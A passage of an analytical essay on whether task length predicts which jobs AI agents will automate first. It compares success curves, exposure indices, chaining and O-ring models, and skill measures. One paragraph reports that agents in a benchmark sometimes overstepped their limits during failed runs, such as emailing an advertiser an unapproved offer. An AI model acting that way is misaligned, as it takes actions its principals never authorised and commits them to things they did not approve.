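| MIT survey | 1.5 hours | A worker judges the reply usable without edits | 70% |
| GDPval | 5 hours (median) | An expert rates it at least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | A client would accept it in place of the freelancer's work | 2.5% |

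Most of the drop in success across this table must come from differences in the kind of work, the tools it needs and the standard that evaluators apply, rather than from length. On the survey's own curve, going from 1.5 hours to 11.5 would only lower the best models' success from 70% to about 64%. METR's steeper curve doesn't explain the drop either. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's tasks, so with a slope of −2 it should have completed about a quarter of projects lasting 11.5 hours, but it completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects.

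Agents can also be unreliable on short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday work inside a simulated organisation. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it succeeded at least once on 84% but every time on only 50%. In half of the tasks with mixed results, the agent did something it was not supposed to do during a failed run, such as emailing an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. A person might need only a few minutes to write that email but would still have to know who can approve a discount.

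Outside software, agents tend to do worse on longer tasks, but length predicts success only weakly when the kind of work and the standard for judging it also vary. Length is more useful for comparing similar tasks that the same person would check in the same way, such as a one-month reconciliation and a twelve-month one.

How useful task length is as a predictor depends on the true slope. If −0.14 is right for office work, a firm could reasonably ignore length when deciding what to automate. If noise and short replies have hidden a slope of around −0.5, making a task a hundred times longer would lower the success rate from 64% to 39%, and length would matter a good deal. Settling this would require a study in which agents with tools do complete tasks from many occupations, with measured human times and more than one person marking each result.

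## Turning task scores into a ranking of jobs

Ranking jobs requires combining success rates on many tasks into one number per job. The simplest method is an average weighted by the time spent on each task, but this leaves out anything about a job beyond its individual tasks.

### A length-based job score

The score multiplies each task's time share by an agent's predicted success at that task's length, then adds up the results:

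job score = *s*₁ × *p*(*t*₁) + *s*₂ × *p*(*t*₂) + …

Here *s* is the share of working time spent on a task, *t* is the task's length, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success read off the success–length curve.

This example compares two invented jobs, given an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours. In job A, 15-minute tasks take up 80% of working time and 8-hour tasks take up 20%. In job B, 15-minute tasks take up 30% and 40-hour tasks take up 70%. Job A is closer to the work of an accounts payable clerk, and job B is closer to that of a full-charge bookkeeper.

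The MIT paper *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* reports a slope of −1.08 in METR's data. At that slope, if an agent has a 50% chance of success on an 8-hour task, its log-odds of success on a 15-minute task are −1.08 × log₁₀(0.25/8), or 1.63, which is a chance of 83.6%. Its chance on a 40-hour task is 32.0%.

- Job A: 0.8 × 83.6% + 0.2 × 50% = 77%
- Job B: 0.3 × 83.6% + 0.7 × 32.0% = 47%

The next table repeats the calculation with the slope of −0.27 from the researchers' own survey.

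| | Slope −1.08 | Slope −0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 84% | 60% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 32% | 45% |
| Score for job A | 77% | 58% |
| Score for job B | 47% | 50% |

Job A stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 8. Other differences between jobs can outweigh a lead of that size. In the MIT survey, models produced usable replies 66% of the time in personal care and 50% in legal work, a gap of 16 points.

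Job A would lead on any curve that falls with task length, because a larger share of its working time goes to tasks shorter than any given length. Many pairs of jobs have no such fixed order. Suppose job C consists entirely of 4-hour tasks, while job D is half 15-minute tasks and half 40-hour tasks. With a slope of −1.08 and a one-hour horizon, D scores 40% and C scores 34%. With a 40-hour horizon, C scores 75% and D scores 71%. The ranking of C and D therefore depends on the horizon at the time of the calculation.

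Somebody still has to find the agent's mistakes, so a score of 77% doesn't mean a firm could hand over 77% of job A. A stricter score would count only the time spent on tasks where the agent reaches some minimum success rate. If the minimum is 80%, job A scores 80% and job B scores 30% on the steeper curve, and both score zero on the flatter one.

### Counting tasks or counting hours

The time shares matter as much as the slope. If every kind of task counted equally, regardless of how much time it took, jobs A and B would score 67% and 58% on the steeper curve, and most of the 30-point gap would disappear. Published exposure rankings have often weighted tasks roughly this way. The best-known one, by Eloundou and colleagues, gives a full point to each task listed in O*NET as core to the occupation and half a point to each supplemental task.

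Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recalculated that ranking with their estimated time shares, keeping the same kind of task ratings.

| Occupation | Exposed share of tasks | Exposed share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
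| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 76% | 80% |

Massage therapists' exposed tasks include writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients, which take up little of their day. Forest workers keep tallies of trees, but they spend far more time cutting them down and driving machinery. Actuaries, by contrast, spend most of their hours on the exposed tasks of analysing statistics and calculating premiums, even though most entries on their task list involve dealing with people, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies.

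Time weighting lowered the scores of most occupations but raised those of the most exposed. It also replaced 11 of the top 25 occupations. Nine of those dropped were clerical or customer service jobs by the researchers' count, including telemarketers, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks. The occupations added included actuaries, statisticians, economists and computer programmers.

Bookkeepers dropped out of the top 25 even though their score went up, because the score needed to make the list rose from 73% to 87%. The scores of brokerage clerks and desktop publishers also rose as they left the list. Data entry keyers, payroll clerks and typists stayed on it, with between 90% and 94% of their time exposed. Clerical work still looks highly exposed, and analytical work now looks about as exposed.

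The method may exaggerate that catching up because it assigns leftover time to the longest task, which for an actuary is probably analysis. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided the day more evenly, the overall spread of exposure hardly changed, but that doesn't show the same 25 occupations would still rank highest.

An exposure rating also doesn't account for task length. A ten-minute task and a two-week task both count in full if AI could halve the time they take. If all of an actuary's exposed work came in 40-hour tasks and the agent from the first example attempted them, the actuary's score would fall from 89% to 28% with a slope of −1.08, or to 40% with a slope of −0.27. Weighting by time moves long analytical work up the ranking, and allowing for failure on long tasks moves it back down. Making only one of these corrections could produce a more misleading ranking than making neither.

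Another choice is how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with software or company-system connections that don't exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) give them half. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) built a new index, calibrated it to real usage, and varied this credit. With half credit, the new index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index, and with no credit it counted more. The paper argues that no data can settle the right amount. Depending on the credit, a bookkeeper whose every task required an agent to have access to the firm's ledger could score anything from 0% to 100%.

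### Effective AI coverage

Anthropic calculates a score with nearly the same structure as the length-based one, but it uses Claude's success rates in real conversations instead of success rates predicted from task length. The score, called "effective AI coverage", is the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully. Anthropic weights each task's success rate by the share of the worker's time the task takes, and counts tasks missing from the usage data as zero.

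Counting the tasks that people bring to Claude would rank jobs differently. Users had brought Claude only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of the two, reading source documents and entering the data, is most of the job, and Claude usually does it well. Data entry therefore has one of the highest scores of any occupation. Microbiologists score lower than their task count suggests because the half of their tasks that appear in the data doesn't include the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

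Radiologists move up the ranking for the same reason as data entry workers. Their two biggest tasks are interpreting images and writing reports on them, and Claude has high success rates on both. This fits the idea that agents will take over short expert tasks early, although success rates from chat conversations don't show that hospitals would let software read scans alone.

In Anthropic's data, 49% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. Occupations with nearly every task in the data generally had effective coverage below the share of their tasks that appeared, because Claude failed at some of the tasks or people used it only for the quick ones.

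Like all usage data, the measure has a selection problem, because people choose what to bring to the AI. It also depends on matching conversations to tasks, and a match can mean different things. Anthropic acknowledges that a conversation about data entry probably replaces work someone would have done by hand, but one matched to a teacher's task of giving lectures may not shorten any lecture.

### When one check covers several steps

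All these scores assume that handing one task to AI doesn't change how much work it takes to hand over the others. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a job is a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result, repeating until an attempt passes. On average, using AI for a step takes the time for one check divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

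AI can also do several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the last one. The paper calls this a chain. A chain's time is the time for that one check divided by the chance that every step succeeds. One of the paper's examples has three steps, with all times in the same arbitrary unit.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI and checks |
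|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides step by step, a person does steps 1 and 2, AI does step 3, and the total is 35.4. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. AI takes over step 2 even though a person is much better at it, because having a person do that step would break up the sequence that AI can otherwise complete with a single check at the end.

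The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, using AI saves nothing and the work costs 28. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both, one check covers them, and the total cost falls to about 24. Both arrangements would get the same exposure score.

The three-step chain succeeds on only about one attempt in four, so the saving depends on each new attempt having an independent chance of success. But in METR's tests, repeated runs at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. The model also assumes that checking the last step takes no longer when AI did the earlier steps too, and that this check catches any mistakes in them. Demirer and colleagues point out that the mechanism would still work with a small extra cost for each step, but not with a large one.

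For short tasks, the time spent checking can matter more than the agent's success rate. Suppose an hour of a clerk's work consists of 20 three-minute steps, each of which takes two minutes to check, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. Checking every step takes 40 minutes, so even an agent that made no mistakes would save only 20 minutes.

- If the steps are unrelated, each needs its own check, and the hour's work takes 42 minutes of the clerk's time.
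- If each step feeds into the next and a two-minute check at the end is enough, it takes under 6 minutes.
- If the check at the end takes 20 minutes, it takes 56 minutes.

Short, separable tasks are therefore the easiest for an agent to get right but can be the most expensive to check, which counts against the prediction that they will be automated first. The objection is weaker when a firm can tolerate some errors. An employer with 500 separate invoices can check a sample and accept a few mistakes. The model leaves out this option.

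The model also implies that automation comes in jumps. In a two-step example, AI succeeds at the easier step with probability *α* and at the harder one with probability *α*¹¹. Doing both by hand costs 14. As *α* rises from 0.50 to 0.92, AI does only the easier step and the cost falls to a little over 10. Above 0.92, chaining the two steps costs less, and the cost falls to 4 as *α* reaches 1. Someone who extrapolated from the slow early savings would badly underestimate the later ones.

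### How much evidence there is for chains

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with data on which tasks people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They also used a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order of tasks.

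Runs of adjacent tasks with AI use averaged 1.45 tasks in the O*NET data and 1.16 steps in the business processes. Both averages are higher than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data, but most runs still consist of a single task.

The researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that a task was four to six percentage points more likely to have AI use for each adjacent task that also had it. Only 13% of O*NET tasks had any AI use, so this increase isn't trivial. AI use in tasks two places away made no clear difference.

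They also tested whether scattering the exposed steps through a workflow reduces AI use. In the business processes, the share of steps with AI use was about a third of a standard deviation lower when scattering was one standard deviation higher. In the O*NET data they found no clear effect, possibly because a language model had guessed the order of the steps.

The results fit the model, but they are weak evidence that firms run chains. The usage data pool conversations from many unconnected people, so two adjacent tasks can both show AI use even if nobody handed them over together. Similar tasks may also happen to be next to each other. Each step in the business processes took its label from the O*NET task with the closest wording, so neighbouring steps could have received the same label only because they were worded similarly. The researchers describe their findings as associations rather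 than causal effects.

### When the remaining tasks gain value

Chaining suggests that adding up tasks can understate how much of a job AI will take over, but Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that this method overstates displacement. The economist Michael Kremer used the term "O-ring" in 1993 for production in which one bad component can ruin everything else, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

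Imas sets out the model step by step. A worker divides *h* hours evenly among *n* tasks, and the quality of each is *a* × *h*/*n*, where *a* is her productivity. Her output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. If machines take over *k* tasks at quality *θ*, she has *h*/(*n* − *k*) hours for each of the rest, and output becomes:

*θ*^*k* × (*a* × *h*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

The table describes a hypothetical job with four tasks and an eight-hour day. The worker's original output is set at 1, and machines are assumed to match her original quality.

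| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | None | 1 |

After machines take over three of the job's four tasks, an exposure index would rate the job 75% exposed, yet the worker produces four times as much as before. Replacing her on the last task would cut output by three quarters. A machine that does the first task only 42% as well as she did leaves output unchanged, so even a poor machine can be worth having. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

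The gains are so large because the model assumes that spending twice as long on a task makes the result twice as good. That might be roughly true of preparing for a negotiation, at least for a while, but an invoice is recorded either correctly or incorrectly, so a clerk with more time for each remaining invoice wouldn't gain much. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans expects the focus effect mainly in professional services, medicine and management, and says displacement may be more direct in clerical work. Higher output per worker also doesn't guarantee more jobs, since the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy.

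Adding up tasks is therefore most accurate for jobs made of short, separable tasks, such as processing invoices, where an error in one does not affect the next, and least accurate for long, connected work such as a year-end close. If the O-ring argument is right, a length-based score overstates displacement more for job B than for job A, so the gap in displacement between them is wider than the gap between their scores.

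Firms can also change what a job contains. Gans imagines a hospital in which AI reads the scans. The hospital could combine the radiologist's consultations with oversight of the AI system in one job, or give each to a different specialist. Demirer and colleagues conclude that AI could make jobs broader, by reducing the skill that a broad job requires, or narrower, by making it easier to pass work between people. Anyone who scores today's job titles is assuming that the jobs will become neither broader nor narrower.

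### One short task many times, or many short tasks

Two jobs made up entirely of short tasks can differ in how likely they are to disappear, even when their scores are the same. Suppose a clerk does one kind of 15-minute task 32 times a day, and an office assistant does 32 different 15-minute tasks once each. With an 8-hour horizon and a slope of −1.08, both jobs score 84%.

Now suppose that an agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given kind of task, which exaggerates the consistency in METR's data. The chance that the agent can do the clerk's entire job is then 84%. It can do about 27 of the assistant's 32 tasks, but the chance that it can do all 32 is only 0.3% if success on each kind is independent of success on the others. This supports Imas's view that jobs with few distinct tasks are at greater risk. It also fits the data entry workers, who spend most of their time on one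 task.

Having many different tasks protects the assistant's job less than it seems to. The five tasks the agent can't do take her about 80 minutes a day, so a firm with six assistants could give all the leftover tasks to one of them and let the other five go. Pooling is easy when tasks are short and separable, because the person who takes them over doesn't need to know what came before. Pooling is much harder for six sets of company accounts, where each leftover piece depends on months of earlier decisions.

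If the remaining tasks can be pooled among fewer workers, there is reason to expect job losses in short-task work even where AI can't do everything. A ranking based on O*NET would miss some differences in whether tasks can be pooled, because O*NET gives accounts payable clerks and full-charge bookkeepers the same list of 28 tasks.

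## Testing task length against skill measures

Ranking jobs by task length is useful only if it predicts automation better than ranking them by skill, which economists have done for decades. Task length and skill are hard to separate because long tasks are more common in jobs that require a lot of education. If AI does worse at engineering than at care work, it could be because engineering tasks take longer or because they require more knowledge.

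### What the other measures score

Epoch AI's review covers several measures besides the routine-task measure of Autor, Levy and Murnane and the time-saving ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. In 2019, the economist Michael Webb looked for tasks whose descriptions share verbs and nouns with AI patents. Felten and colleagues linked progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities each occupation requires.

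*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard is often easy for AI, and vice versa. One explanation is that evolution has had so long to refine skills like grasping that nearly everyone has them, whereas mathematics is a recent skill and ability at it varies a lot between people. Schaal had three language models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four factors: how much human performance varies, the amount of training data, the role of tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words), and any built-in advantage the brain has over neural networks. The index averages the four scores.

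The table gives examples of the jobs each measure puts first and last. All but Schaal's come from Epoch AI's review.

| Measure | What it scores | Among the most exposed | Among the least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor, Levy and Murnane | Following explicit rules | Office clerks, customer service clerks | Drivers, health professionals |
| Webb | Overlap with AI patents | Clinical laboratory technicians, optometrists | Food preparation workers, mail carriers |
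| Felten and colleagues | Abilities linked to AI benchmarks | Genetic counsellors, actuaries | Dancers, fitness trainers |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Halving the time a task takes | Mathematicians, accountants and auditors | Athletes, agricultural equipment operators |
| Schaal | Four traits based on Moravec's paradox | Online merchants, logistics analysts | Riggers, power-line installers |

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) argue in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* that exposure measures disagree because they combine separate obstacles in a single number. Their own system, published by George Washington University, uses three separate scales, each from 0 to 4.

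- **Cognitive complexity.** At 1, someone could write a complete manual for the task. At 2, the worker has to use judgement, and at 3 only a specialist can do it. At 4, the worker is producing knowledge that others will use as a manual.
- **Deployment difficulty.** This runs from purely digital work to physical work in which even a five-second pause would cause failure.
- **Regulatory restriction.** This runs from no barrier to acts that require a person by definition, such as sworn testimony.

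They find that 40.2% of US labour time goes to tasks that score 2 or lower for complexity, are purely digital and face no professional or legal barrier. Like Eloundou, they assess whether AI could halve the time a worker needs, not whether it could replace the worker.

None of these scales measures length. On the complexity scale, much of a year-end close would probably score 1 or 2, because a manual can cover most of the procedure, while interpreting an X-ray would score 3. The complexity scale therefore predicts that AI will be able to do the close before it can interpret the X-ray, the opposite of what task length predicts.

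Autor and Thompson's work on expertise predicts what happens to pay and employment in a job once software has taken over its easier tasks, as with bookkeepers, or its harder ones, as with inventory clerks. It doesn't predict which job software will take over first. Anthropic tried a simple version of this analysis by removing from each occupation the tasks that people already bring to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payment collection, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. In most occupations, the remaining tasks required less education than the full job, so people aren't using Claude mainly for the least skilled parts of their work.

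### Where earlier measures failed

Most of these measures gave no dates, so they can't have been early or late. Their rankings could still be wrong, and some were.

Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations and put about half of jobs at high risk. Arntz and colleagues looked at individual tasks in 2016 and found a share of only 9% across OECD countries, according to Epoch AI. Webb rated office and administrative work as less automatable than most work, and farming and mining as more automatable. Those ratings were based on patents from before generative AI, such as patents for systems that sort agricultural products. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated how well tasks suit machine learning. They gave generally low scores to customer support, translation, software engineering and management consulting, but case studies later found substantial effects of AI in all four.

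Among the older measures, Felten's rated all four of those fields as highly exposed, and Webb's gave high scores to programmers and management analysts. But even the two AI measures that agreed most in Epoch AI's comparison, Felten's and Brynjolfsson's, shared only 8% of their variation.

Some more recent measures agree better. Schaal's index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou's, but negatively with those of Frey and Osborne, Felten, and Brynjolfsson. Both Schaal and Eloundou had language models rate the same list of tasks, so some of their agreement may come from the method. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a 2026 comparison of seven leading measures by Gimbel and colleagues, which found the least agreement among the most exposed occupations, the ones that matter for predicting which jobs are automated first. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, notes that most of the available evidence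 still consists of such advance ratings.

One advantage of task length over ratings of what AI can do is that it stays the same when a better model is released. A year-end close still takes a bookkeeper just as long, so researchers only have to update the agent's time horizon. But a ranking based on task length can still be wrong if length isn't what makes the tasks hard.

### How much the answer depends on the measure

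Mouchel and colleagues recalculated their exposure index under different assumptions. The most important assumption was how much credit to give tasks that need extra software, deeper integration or image processing before AI can speed them up. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. The 2023 scores are Eloundou's, and the 2026 scores are the version Mouchel and colleagues calibrated to Claude usage.

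| Credit for such tasks | 2023 scores | 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The results also depended on the instructions given to the rating models. In the uncalibrated version, giving the models news and research passages, facts about the workplace and a method for breaking down each task cut the estimated number of exposed workers from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. Scores for individual occupations changed a lot between the 2023 version and the calibrated 2026 version. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

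The ranking of occupations is more stable than the number of exposed workers, but it still depends on the scoring. The 2023 and 2026 rankings correlate at 0.92 with half credit and 0.54 with no credit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that weighting tasks by time also changes the ranking.

Mouchel and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify tasks that people use Claude for, on 3,391 tasks they had kept out of the fitting. They compared pairs of tasks, one with recorded use and one without. The used task had the higher score in 77% of pairs with the 2023 scores and in 79% to 82% with the four versions of the new index. But Anthropic's usage measure counts a task as used only if its 2023 score was at least 0.5, which favors the 2023 scores. Among tasks that meet this threshold, the used task scored higher in 54% of pairs with the 2023 scores, barely above the 50% expected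 by chance, and in 64% to 67% with the new index.

Calibration also makes it harder to compare length with skill, because it shifts exposure towards better-paid jobs, where many of Claude's users work. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7% on the 2023 scores to 0.5% on the calibrated ones. Among the highest-paid fifth, it rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Better-paid workers tend to be more educated, so testing a skill measure against the calibrated index would partly test who uses Claude. Using actual success rates as the outcome avoids this problem.

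### A fair comparison

A fair test of length against skill has five steps.

1. **Choose one outcome in advance.** It could be success, use or employment, and the choice can decide the winner. Anthropic found that Claude speeds up tasks about 9 times when the prompt takes 12 years of schooling to understand and 12 times when it takes 16. Success falls slightly as schooling rises, and the share of conversations that automate a task hardly changes.
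2. **Put both predictors on the same scale.** A tenfold increase in length and an extra year of schooling aren't comparable units, but a standard deviation of each is. In the MIT survey, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the middle 80% of task lengths run from half an hour to 25 hours. If the logarithms are roughly bell-shaped, one standard deviation is about two-thirds of a tenfold increase, and the slope of −0.27 becomes −0.18 per standard deviation.
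3. **Enter both in the same regression.** Scores such as Frey and Osborne's do predict which occupations O*NET later records as more automated. Epoch AI notes that they stopped being informative once researchers added ordinary job characteristics, such as whether equipment sets the pace of work.
4. **Compare tasks within the same occupation.** This removes everything that differs between, say, nurses and lawyers. It also removes the education an occupation requires, so the skill measure has to vary from task to task.
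5. **Judge the predictions on new data.** For a ranking of jobs, that means leaving out whole occupations, because tasks from the same occupation resemble one another.

The same test applies to newer skill measures. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) scores tasks by whether the worker produces a first version or judges whether the result is correct. On 200 tasks, the score correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders, but it added only modest predictive power to O*NET's existing ratings of evaluation work. Its relation to employment growth largely reflects differences between families of occupations, so a comparison that skipped the fourth step would overstate how informative the score is about individual jobs.

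Even a regression that follows all five steps can favour the wrong predictor if one is measured less accurately. Suppose that only length affects success, and that raising it by one standard deviation has an effect of 1. Let *ρ* be the correlation between true length and schooling, and let *λ* be the share of the variation in measured length that is real. With perfectly measured schooling and a linear regression, the standardised coefficients are:

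- Measured length: √*λ* × (1 − *ρ*²)/(1 − *λρ*²)
- Schooling: *ρ* × (1 − *λ*)/(1 − *λρ*²)

With *ρ* = 0.7 and *λ* = 0.45, length has a coefficient of 0.44 and schooling 0.49, even though schooling has no effect. Developers' forecasts of their own software tickets would imply a *λ* of 0.45, and a language model's estimates could easily be worse. A test that uses estimated task lengths is therefore biased towards skill, and a result favouring skill would be weak evidence until someone had repeated the test with timed tasks.

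### Length and education across 22 job families

The job families in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* show how easily education can pass for length. The calculation starts by ranking the families by average task length and again by the share of usable replies, and taking the difference *d* between each family's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 2,921.5, so Spearman's rank correlation is:

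1 − (6 × 2,921.5)/(22 × (22² − 1)) = −0.65

Job families with longer tasks tend to have lower success rates. Architecture and engineering has the longest tasks, at 21.3 hours, and the third-lowest success rate. Healthcare support has the shortest tasks, at 1.3 hours, and one of the highest success rates.

The next step is to add education. The survey doesn't report education levels by job family, but the official classification can serve as a rough substitute. Ten families, from management to healthcare practitioners, cover managerial and professional work, much of which requires a degree. The other twelve cover service, sales, office and manual work.

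| | Ten professional families | Twelve other families |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the families' task lengths | 13.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Average success rate | 57% | 66% |
| Rank correlation of length and success within the group | −0.49 | 0.23 |

A partial correlation estimates how closely length and success are related once the professional split is held fixed. The split has a correlation of 0.734 with the length ranks and −0.814 with the success ranks, and the unrounded correlation of length and success is −0.651. The partial correlation is:

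(−0.651 + 0.734 × 0.814)/√((1 − 0.734²) × (1 − 0.814²)) = −0.14

Most of the relation between task length and success disappears when the professional split is held fixed. When length is held fixed instead, the professional split still has a correlation of −0.65 with success. Across task families, whether a family is professional is a much more useful predictor than the length of its tasks.

That doesn't settle whether task length or skill better explains success rates, because so few job families separate the two. Healthcare practitioners are highly educated but have short tasks, averaging 3.8 hours, and their success rate of 65% is the highest of the ten professional families, which favours length. Construction favours skill, because it requires less formal education and its success rate of 68% is among the highest of all families, even though its tasks are long, averaging 12.1 hours.

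Construction's average comes from only about 133 scenarios, however, and a few very long tasks can raise an average a lot. Across the survey, the average task length is 10.6 hours and the median is 2.75 hours. A single family can also affect the results substantially. Removing legal work, which has the lowest success rate and only about 120 scenarios, strengthens the correlation within the professional group from −0.49 to −0.78.

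The survey's design may also exaggerate the role of education. GPT-5, which wrote the scenarios, was told to match their difficulty to each occupation's typical education and training. An engineer's scenario was therefore supposed to be harder than a care worker's, regardless of its length.

The survey's individual ratings give more support to length as a predictor. When the MIT researchers adjusted for the education, expertise, income and other characteristics of the workers who judged the replies, the slope only moved from −0.27 to −0.24. Within occupations, the slope is −0.17, about 70% of the adjusted −0.24, so most of the relation remains when the occupation's education requirement can't be the cause. The longer tasks in an occupation, such as a bookkeeper's year-end close, may also need more expertise, so −0.17 isn't necessarily the effect of length alone.

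### Schooling and length in conversations with Claude

Anthropic measured both schooling and task length on the same chat platform. Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks whose prompts take less than a high school education to understand, such as basic questions about products. It succeeded at 66% of college-level tasks, such as developing an analysis plan.

The success rate in chats also falls slowly with task length, and by extrapolation reaches 50% only at about 19 hours. The average chat task would take a person 3.1 hours, and the overall success rate is 67%. If the decline is a straight line through those two points, success falls by about 1.1 percentage points for each extra hour. Going from a one-hour task to a five-hour task would lower success by about 4 points, as much as the whole gap in schooling, and going to a ten-hour task would lower it by nearly 10.

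On these figures, task length matters more than schooling if Claude's users bring it many one-hour tasks and many ten-hour tasks. If most tasks take between one and five hours, the two are about equally important. A proper comparison would need the standard deviations of both predictors and a model that includes both.

The 4-point gap in schooling comes from a different platform than the 15-point drop with length, which comes from Anthropic's API data. Comparing the two directly would overstate the advantage of length.

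The schooling measure is also a weak stand-in for skill, because it records how much education someone would need to understand the prompt, not to do the task. For example, "Draft a defence to this claim" is easy to understand, but writing a good defence takes legal training. The measure does correlate with the share of an occupation's workers who have a degree, but it probably understates how much expertise matters.

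Differences between users could create or hide a gap of 4 points. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that experienced users' advantage over newcomers is as large as that gap, even after all of Anthropic's statistical adjustments. If experienced users also write more demanding prompts, Claude's disadvantage on college-level tasks is larger than the measured gap.

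Anthropic has run a regression that includes both schooling and task length, but it compares places instead of tasks. Countries whose users write prompts that require more schooling have lower success rates. Among US states, prompts that require more schooling are associated with higher success rates, but the relation is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task length, income per person and several other factors. Neither result shows which tasks an agent can do, since people in different places bring Claude different work.

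### What tests of agents add

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes the work of operating software, which chats and short replies leave out. Its researchers grouped tasks by how hard they expected people to find them and recorded how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks they rated hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones.

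Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, as we would expect if length matters. But nearly half of the easy tasks were hard for agents, largely because the agents had to read screens and interact with programs. A short task can therefore be too hard for agents for a reason that neither length nor education measures.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers in several fields. Agents came closest to human quality in writing and data analysis, but did only a mediocre job of administrative and repetitive computer work, which requires less expertise. This result fits poorly with the routine-task measure, and also with task length if the administrative tasks were short, as many are in ordinary office work. Newer agents may have narrowed the gap, but the result is another reason to measure how much a task depends on using software.

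### The regression that would settle it

There appears to be no published study that directly compares task length with skill as predictors of what agents can do across occupations. The regression itself is simple:

log-odds of success = *occupation* + *agent* + *βL* + *γS* + *θV*

*L* is the logarithm of the time people take to do a task, *S* is the skill the task requires, and *V* is how much it depends on reading screens and operating software. All three are measured in standard deviations. The first two terms give each occupation and each agent its own starting level. The times should come from people who did the tasks, and the skill ratings could use something like the complexity scale of Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga.

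If *β* is clearly negative and hardly changes when *S* is added, skill doesn't explain why length predicts automation. If *β* shrinks to almost nothing while *γ* stays negative, length predicted automation mostly because it was correlated with skill. If both coefficients stay negative, a ranking of jobs should use both length and skill.

That version tests the order of tasks within jobs. To test the order of jobs, researchers would drop the occupation term, fit the regression on some occupations and predict success in the others. They would repeat this using length alone, skill alone and both together, then compare the prediction errors.

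The choice of tasks matters as much as the formula. With a correlation of 0.7 between length and skill, a study needs about twice as many tasks to estimate either effect as precisely as it could if they were unrelated. Researchers can avoid this by deliberately choosing tasks on which the two measures disagree. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) takes a similar approach to comparing exposure measures. It scores how feasible it would be to train AI for each job by reinforcement learning, then picks out occupations that are above the median on this score but below it on Eloundou's, and the reverse. For length and skill, the four groups might include these tasks:

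| | Little training | Years of training |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Matching an invoice | Reading an X-ray |
| Long | Organising an office move | Auditing a company's accounts |

Taking equal numbers from each group would make length and skill nearly unrelated in the sample. The most informative comparison is between X-rays and office moves, because length and skill predict opposite results.

The MIT researchers could run a rough version of this test now, since the workers in their survey also rated how difficult each task is. Adding those ratings to the comparison within occupations would show whether the slope of −0.17 remains after accounting for difficulty. It would be better to have other people rate the difficulty, because a worker who has just read five poor replies may be more likely to call the task hard.

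## Checking the ranking against agent deployment

If task length decides what agents automate first, we should see organisations delegate short tasks before long ones. Success rates alone can't confirm this, because a firm may keep a task that agents do well or delegate one they often get wrong. The most detailed evidence on what organisations delegate comes from AI companies' reports on their own staff and customers.

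### Research tasks at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a report on how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
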